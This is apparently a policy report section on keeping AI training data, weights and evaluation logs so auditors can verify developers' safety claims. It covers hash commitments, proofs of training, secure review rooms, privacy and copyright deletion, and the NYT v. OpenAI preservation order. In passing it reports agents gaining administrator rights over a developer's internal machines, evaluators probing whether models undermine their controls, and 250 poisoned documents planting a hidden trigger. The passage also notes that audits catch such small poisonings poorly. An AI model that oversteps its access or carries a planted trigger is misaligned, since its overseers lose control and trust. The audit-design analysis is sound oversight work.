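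OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work on an agreed scope in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

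Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo warned that the limits might prevent it from determining whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public knows about the limits because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work. The nearest equivalent in science is a paper's statement that its data are restricted and why.

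Evaluators inside a company can see records while they are fresh and question the people who made them, but a retention rule is still needed. If someone finds a fault in 2030, Transluce's six weeks will be long over, and whoever investigates will need the logs that Transluce read. The evaluators' own notes should have the same protection as a financial auditor's working papers. Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment, so any notes that stay on those machines are in the custody of the company under review.

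Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company can therefore change the terms from one evaluation to the next, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Reading records in a secure room

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive even for those auditors. The full report would go to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator, and the public would receive a redacted version.

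Courts have already dealt with restricted access to AI training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. In a separate case, experts for the New York Times searched the data on machines that OpenAI provided. That November the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the results, after the plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts could no longer use it to show where articles had appeared. OpenAI attributed the loss to a change of settings that the plaintiffs had requested. Whoever was at fault, an auditor's search results need to be stored where the company's engineers can't alter them, with a fingerprint of each file kept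 outside the company.

A single offline computer would also be too slow for most audits. METR's analysis at OpenAI needed far more computing power, as would searching a whole training corpus. In practice the secure room would be a section of the company's own data centre. Auditors would send in their search programs, and someone would check the results for secrets before releasing them. If only the company did the checking, it could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it confidential, so a third party would have to settle disputes.

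The example model's records might be divided up as follows.

| Record | What the public sees | Who may use the rest | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Name and date of each test, number of runs, reason for closure | Auditors; a regulator after an incident | Review room |
| Data manifest | Size of each type of source; one fingerprint for the whole list | Auditors | Review room |
| Text of the corpus | The same description | Auditors' search programs; people read only the matches | Company data centre |
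| Weights | A fingerprint of each version | Auditors may run the model but not copy it | Company data centre |
| Dangerous material removed from the corpus | Categories and counts | A few vetted specialists | Separate offline store |

### Proving that a file has not changed

A company can prove that a secret file existed by a certain date without making the file public. A program called a hash function computes a code from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same code. If a developer deposits the code for a log in June 2027 and an auditor computes the same code from the log in 2032, the auditor can conclude that this exact log existed by June 2027.

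A training corpus needs an extra step, because an auditor may want to check one document out of 40 billion. The developer computes a code for every document, joins the codes in pairs and computes a new code for each pair. It repeats this until one code, the root, remains, which takes about 36 rounds. The developer only has to deposit the root. To prove that a document was on the list, it shows the auditor the document and one neighbouring code from each round, about 1.2 kilobytes of codes in all. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the deposited one, without learning anything about the other documents.

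Publishing the code of every document would reveal which sources the developer used, because anyone with a copy of a news article could compute its code and look it up in the list. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before computing the code, and keeping the strings in its archive.

None of this proves that the model trained on those documents, because a company could deposit the root of a clean corpus and train on a different one.

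### Proving what a model was trained on

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed that gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call any method by which a developer can convince a checker of the data behind a set of weights a "proof of training data". Their approach combines several checks, which an auditor could run in this order:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random seed that sets the model's starting weights, so that it can't search for a convenient one afterwards.
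2. During training, it records the data in the order the model sees them, along with the code, the settings and regular checkpoints. It deposits the fingerprints.
3. Afterwards, the auditor opens the records in a secure setting and confirms that the fingerprints match.
4. The auditor picks a stretch between two checkpoints, starts from the first, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the second. The two should agree apart from small rounding differences.
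5. For other stretches, the auditor uses a cheaper test. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data listed just before it, the developer probably did not use that data.

In experiments with small language models, these checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack from earlier research on proofs of training.

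The fourth step is expensive for a large model. If a $500 million training run has a thousand evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one stretch costs about $500,000. If the developer lied about ten of the thousand stretches, an auditor who repeated ten at random would spend $5 million and have only about a 10 percent chance of picking a false one. Auditors therefore have to rely mostly on the cheaper memory test.

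This also affects which checkpoints to keep. If a company keeps every fiftieth checkpoint, an auditor who wants to repeat part of the training can start only from those 20, and the company knows in advance which they are. It would be better for the outside depositary to choose a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random after training ends, and for the company to keep those too. Ten extra pairs would take up at most 280 terabytes and cost about $3,400 a year in archive storage.

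Later work has tried to eliminate the rounding differences, which give a dishonest developer room to hide small changes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results and records the doubtful rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Exactly repeatable training of the kind DeepSeek built for V4 could make exact reproduction possible at full scale, as long as the auditor uses matching hardware and software. An auditor could then check a repeated stretch of training by its fingerprint alone, because a single differing bit would reveal a false record.

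Another line of research aims to let auditors check how a model was trained without seeing the model or its data. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party proves that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) used one to show that a hidden model came from correct training on hidden data. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one step of a trillion-parameter model would take almost three years, so for now an auditor of a frontier model still needs the secure room.

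The memory test is good at exposing data that a developer listed but did not use, but much weaker at exposing small amounts of data that the developer used but did not list. Small amounts can matter, since Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An exact repeat of part of the training would catch such documents only if the auditor happened to choose a part that used them.

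A proof also can't show where the data came from. If an older model wrote part of the corpus, the auditor can confirm that the new model trained on that text but not what the older model was trained on. Nor can a proof show that the company had permission to use a book, or that a file labelled "chemistry lessons" is harmless. It covers only one set of weights, so the auditor must separately confirm that customers received those weights. Proofs make a retained corpus more trustworthy. They also give the company another reason to keep it, because every check except the first requires the data.

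### Would an archive help thieves?

One objection to archiving old models is that they could be stolen, which deleting them would prevent. This objection is strongest for a model the company withdrew because of its dangerous abilities. It is weaker for a model in service, whose weights are already on thousands of connected machines.

An archive copy can be much better protected than a working copy because almost nobody needs to use it. The company can encrypt it, store it offline and divide the key so that no single person can open it. The size of the files also helps, since copying out a 2-terabyte set of weights over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The archive also has to be out of reach of the company's own models, given that OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over internal machines in July 2026.

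Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they refer to them only by codename. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These incidents are a good reason to bring auditors to the records instead of sending copies out.

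Dangerous text is harder to handle than weights. The list of what a developer filtered out of a corpus is an index of the most harmful material on the web, and logs from testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain answers that nobody should have. UKRI's draft treats possible harmful uses of research as a reason to share it more restrictively, and does not mention destroying it. The same approach is right for most AI records. For the few items where even a small chance of theft is unacceptable, a rule could allow early destruction once an auditor has read them, recorded what they showed and approved the deletion. The company should not be able to decide alone, because it could claim that an embarrassing log was too dangerous to keep.

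### Records that can be used in court

A company's lawyers may also want logs deleted because a transcript that helps an auditor, such as one in which a model ignored a warning, could help someone suing the company. American federal courts require parties to preserve electronic evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party loses evidence after that, a judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Routine deletion before any dispute is therefore usually safe, and developers can reduce their legal risk by deleting logs quickly. Courts issue preservation orders, such as the one in the New York Times' case, only after a lawsuit has begun.

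This account of the incentives is accurate, and it is the best argument for making retention compulsory. A careful developer that keeps its logs voluntarily takes on a legal risk that its less careful competitor avoids. If the law requires both to keep logs for the same period, neither gains an advantage by deleting them. Old logs can also clear a company by showing that it ran the test it described or that a customer had switched off a safeguard. Judges can give trade secrets some protection in a lawsuit by restricting sensitive documents to the other side's lawyers and experts.

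Even with a compulsory retention period, companies would have a reason to write less down. Engineers who expect a plaintiff to read their messages may stop recording doubts. American law has two partial protections that an AI rule could adapt. One bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil suit for damages, so that investigators can state causes frankly. The other, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, protects the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but leaves the original medical records available to the patient's lawyers.

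The hospital version fits AI better because it protects the discussion without hiding the facts. The audit team's analysis and the company's candid answers to it could not be used in damages suits, while the transcripts would remain available to anyone the model had harmed. A developer would still face more liability than if it had deleted everything, but much of the added liability would be for harm it had caused. Shielding the developer from that liability is a poor reason to leave its safety claims uncheckable.

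## What happens when privacy or copyright law requires deletion?

A web corpus contains the names, arguments and medical histories of people who have never dealt with the developer, and copies of works whose owners never agreed to their use. A retention rule therefore has to specify which records the developer must keep when privacy or copyright law requires deletion, and in what form.

### The European rules and their exceptions

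The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain has its own version. Article 5(1)(e), known as storage limitation, lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, for instance if the organisation no longer needs their data, collected them unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to continue after they object. Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains or requests erasure, so a developer that kept its corpus forever in case someone wanted it would break the law.

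Both rules have exceptions for research. Organisations may store data for longer if they will use them only for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. Under Article 17(3)(d), they may also refuse an erasure request if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Both exceptions depend on the safeguards in Article 89, such as replacing names with codes, or removing identities if the research is possible without them. The MRC tells its researchers that they can keep data indefinitely for research, with appropriate safeguards, but should consider destroying data that nobody is likely to use again.

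People who join a medical study usually know that researchers will store their data, and the MRC expects researchers to honour their agreement with any participant who withdraws. People whose data is in a web corpus made no such agreement.

Article 17 also lets a company refuse erasure if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. The exception for legal claims would cover a current lawsuit, but a general worry that someone may sue one day would not justify keeping 40 billion documents.

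### Is training a commercial model scientific research?

Developers have a reasonable argument that their work counts as scientific research. The GDPR's preamble defines such research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more explicit, covering any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial. A British regulator could therefore hardly reject a developer's claim just because the company sells the result.

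Storing a corpus for auditors is harder to justify as research, because an audit checks a company's statements, which is closer to accounting than to science. The word "solely" is also a problem, because a company that uses the same corpus to train its next product is not keeping it only for research. A developer that overcame both objections would still have to show that erasing a particular document would seriously impair the work, and erasing one page out of 40 billion rarely would. British law also withholds the research exemptions from processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.

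The exception fits narrower activities much better. A company team studying how models memorise text could probably rely on it for the dataset it uses, if that dataset is fixed and the team publishes its results.

The EU may change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR itself for the first time, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The definition would cover research that also serves a commercial interest. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that an official opinion welcomed the idea but asked for a clearer text. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the definition, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

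The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would let companies develop and run AI systems on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training has been legally contested. The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law, and Rudl expects difficult debates (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament is likely to settle its own position in February 2027.

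Making it easier to train on personal data would not necessarily make it easier to keep that data. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to weigh that interest against those of the people in the data, who can object. The Commission's original proposal would have given them an unconditional right to object to AI training, so developers might have received more deletion requests than they do now.

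### Would a statutory duty be firmer?

A law that required developers to keep specified records would give them a firmer basis for refusing erasure than the research exception does. They would no longer have to prove that they were doing research or weigh their interests against those of each person who objected, and they could refuse erasure for as long as the duty lasted.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation can only justify keeping personal data if it comes from EU or member state law, so a retention law in Illinois or New York would not be enough for a European's data. The EU's AI Act requires documentation about training data but does not require keeping the data, and a promise under the voluntary Code of Practice is not a legal obligation. Health information needs a further justification, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest, unless the person has plainly made it public.

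The law would also have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, under which telecoms companies stored records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The records included details such as who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime and set too few limits on access. Two years later it rejected similarly general retention under national laws.

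Evaluation logs should pass this test, since they contain little about outsiders. Customer traffic is much closer to what the court rejected. The storage schedule for the example model included a short record of every customer session, with the time, tools used and outside addresses contacted. If each record were linked to an account, it would closely resemble a telephone company's call log. The developer should separate the records from account names within weeks, and the law should let auditors search them only for a stated purpose.

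### The order to save every deleted chat

In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a court required OpenAI to keep chat logs, some of which it had been deleting. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on millions of Times articles and that ChatGPT could repeat them. The logs were the best evidence of whether ChatGPT did so for real users.

In January 2025 the Times and other newspapers asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "preserve everything" request, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would save these chats without an order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs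 that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and the answers that paying customers received through their own software, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the order "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent", and the company appealed.

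OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of named websites, wherever the users were.

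By then the two sides were arguing about a sample. The newspapers had asked for 120 million chats but agreed to start with 20 million. OpenAI chose these at random from chats dated between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI removed identifying details but then resisted handing over the full sample. Wang ordered it to, and OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein (OpenAI, 2025).

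Stein rejected them on 5 January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than in a wiretapping case, because they had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily, and the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning fits the sample better than it fits the May order, which covered chats that OpenAI would normally have destroyed.

OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, nearly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

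In July 2026 the newspapers again asked the court for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because the originals were gone. They also allege that OpenAI had since June 2023 held a set of 78 million chats with the identities removed, yet told the court that preparing a far smaller set would be slow and expensive. OpenAI denies obstructing the case. In August it accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

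Whoever is right about the sanctions, the blanket order was a poor match for the evidence the newspapers used. Their sample of chats ended in November 2024, before the order took effect. If someone discussed an illness with ChatGPT in July 2025 and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI still had to preserve it for a lawsuit about newspaper articles.

Wang's question in January pointed to a better design. A company can draw a random sample of its traffic every month, remove the identities and copy the sample to a separate store the same day, so that later deletions can't affect it. The rest can then expire on schedule. But when the company decides what to remove, it has to consider what people are likely to use the sample to find out. The newspapers say that even the second version of the sample hid their names and web addresses in many places, which made it hard to search for their articles.

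### Services that keep nothing

Many business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but the provider then has no transcript to give an auditor or a court.

Deletion also makes some misuse harder to detect. A person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each request could look harmless alone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that it then deletes them automatically, unless it has opened a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)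 quotes Anthropic admitting that it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and risky for its business.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) takes a different approach. It previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated monitors look for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. If the monitors find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its type and severity but can't read the conversation. The customer can choose to share more. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

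Anthropic has a similar plan, which would let businesses hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. It scheduled a phased launch to begin in autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers some businesses zero retention for internal use of its Fable models.

Under either system, the customer becomes responsible for keeping the transcripts. This is reasonable for ordinary business but poorly suited to an investigation of the customer, who could delete the evidence. Having the developer keep transcripts for thirty days would not help much either, given that Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

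A retention rule could leave the content with customers and still protect some evidence. The contract would require the customer to keep transcripts for a set period, and its system would automatically send the developer a fingerprint of each one. The developer would keep the fingerprints with its alerts and a record of the model version in use. After a serious alert, the customer would have to preserve the transcripts until a regulator had decided whether to ask for them. If the customer destroyed them, the fingerprints would still show that they had existed, but not what they contained.

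### When keeping the material is the wrong

In some cases the law objects to the copy itself, so locking it away does not solve the problem. The table gives three examples.

| Case | Material destroyed or removed | Evidence that could lawfully remain |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement with Anthropic, 2025 | Files downloaded from two pirate libraries, and copies made from them | List of the books, download records, fingerprints of the files |
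| LAION-5B image dataset, withdrawn in 2023 | 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images | Number and date of removals; image fingerprints held by child protection bodies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data taken without consent, and face recognition models built from users' photos | Sworn statement of deletion, compliance records, test results without personal data |

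In the Anthropic case, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files once it was no longer legally required to preserve them. It did not have to destroy its models. The authors needed a list of the downloaded books to know who was owed money, and such a list contains none of the books' text.

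If a company deletes pirated files too early, it may be destroying evidence. According to the newspapers' July filing, authors suing OpenAI plan a separate motion over its destruction of data related to books. A company that discovers pirated files should therefore stop using them, list and fingerprint them in front of an outside witness, and ask the court or the owners before deleting anything.

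A 2019 European copyright directive lets research organisations that copy works for computer analysis keep the copies to verify their results, provided they store them securely. Companies must rely on a different exception, which lets them keep copies only as long as the analysis requires. A frontier developer that keeps its training corpus for a later audit may fall outside that exception. Legislators who want developers to keep the corpus would need to extend the provision for research organisations to cover audits.

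Courts also disagree about whether a model's weights are a copy of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that an OpenAI model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised. The same month the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. If the Munich view prevails, a copyright owner might be able to demand that a developer destroy a checkpoint that an auditor needs.

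LAION-5B was a list of nearly six billion web links to images, with their captions, published by a German nonprofit and used to train popular image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers should normally keep a list of what their filters removed, but in this case people could use that list to find illegal images. The developer should keep only the count, the date and the filter's version, and leave the image fingerprints to the organisations that already hold them. However, American law requires an online provider that reports such material to preserve the contents of its report for a year, for the police.

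The FTC's orders are the hardest to reconcile with keeping checkpoints. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete models as well as photos, so that it could not profit from data it had obtained by deceiving its users. In 2022 the agency imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Because an auditor can't rerun a deleted model, an independent tester should run an agreed set of tests before the deletion and keep the results, with a fingerprint of the weights.

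Orders like these usually make an exception for material that another law requires the company to keep. A carelessly written retention law could therefore give a developer an excuse to keep a model the FTC had ordered it to destroy. To prevent this, the law should state that a destruction order takes priority, and that only a regulator may hold a sealed copy, for as long as an investigation needs it.

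### A medical post found in 2029

Suppose that in 2025 a woman in Lyon described her epilepsy under her own name on a public patients' forum. The developer in the earlier example copied the page, trained its 2027 model on it, and withdrew the model in June 2029. That September she learns the post is in the training corpus and asks the developer to erase it. The developer normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

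The manifest entry for the post contains its web address, which includes her username, so the entry is personal data even without the text. The company can replace the address with the name of the forum. The fingerprint may identify her too. If the company computed it with a secret random string, it can destroy that string along with the text. Nobody could then link the fingerprint to her post, but the fingerprint would still fit the root deposited in 2027, so the rest of the manifest would remain verifiable. But nobody could later prove which document the entry stood for, because the deletion record would show only that the company had erased a medical forum post at its author's request.

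The company should normally delete the copy of the post in its training corpus, because training is over and losing that copy would not seriously impair any research. It also has to look for the post in its backups, in its sample of the raw crawl and on other pages that quoted it. Such deletions would barely affect searches of the corpus, since even a million requests would remove only 0.0025 percent of its 40 billion documents.

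Those requests would do more damage to tests that repeat part of the training exactly. If the million documents were spread evenly across a thousand stretches of training, each stretch would lose about a thousand of them. Auditors could then no longer reproduce any stretch bit for bit, and engineers could not regenerate a deleted checkpoint exactly. Auditors should therefore run these checks in the first months after training, before many requests arrive, and keep the results.

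The company could refuse her deletion request if an EU law required it to keep the corpus. A well-written law would still allow her post to be deleted unless it mattered to an open investigation, for example because the model had been repeating her diagnosis to strangers. In that case, the company could store the text securely and use it only for the investigation, which the GDPR calls restriction. She might also want the text kept as evidence if she planned to sue, so the company should ask her before deleting it.

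The checkpoint is harder because nobody can look up a post in a model's weights. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The company could test this by giving the model the first half of her post many times and checking whether it produced the rest. It could also compare the probability the model assigns to the real ending with the probabilities it assigns to the endings of similar posts that were not in its training data. A model is much less likely to have memorised a post that appeared once than one copied across hundreds of pages. The test log would contain her post, so the company should keep the scores and delete the text.

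If the model can't reproduce the post, the company has a good case for keeping the checkpoint. If it can, retraining would cost about $500 million for a product already off the market. Further training to stop it reproducing the post would create a different model, and an auditor would still need the original. The best available option is to keep the original offline, where only auditors can run it and a filter blocks her details. A statutory duty to keep the model would help most here, because without one the company would have little basis for keeping weights that contain her diagnosis. A data protection authority could still order the company to erase the model if it found these measures inadequate.

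Her post could also be in the evaluation logs, if an agent read the forum during a test or a tester checked whether the model recited private information. The company can replace her name and diagnosis with a neutral marker and keep the rest of the transcript. Any edit changes a file's fingerprint, so the company should fingerprint each message separately beforehand so that the unedited messages still match. An auditor should watch the edit, since a company could use a privacy request to hide the removal of something else. If the original report stated that the model had recited private text in 12 of 10,000 attempts, and one of those was her post, a later auditor could still read the other 11.
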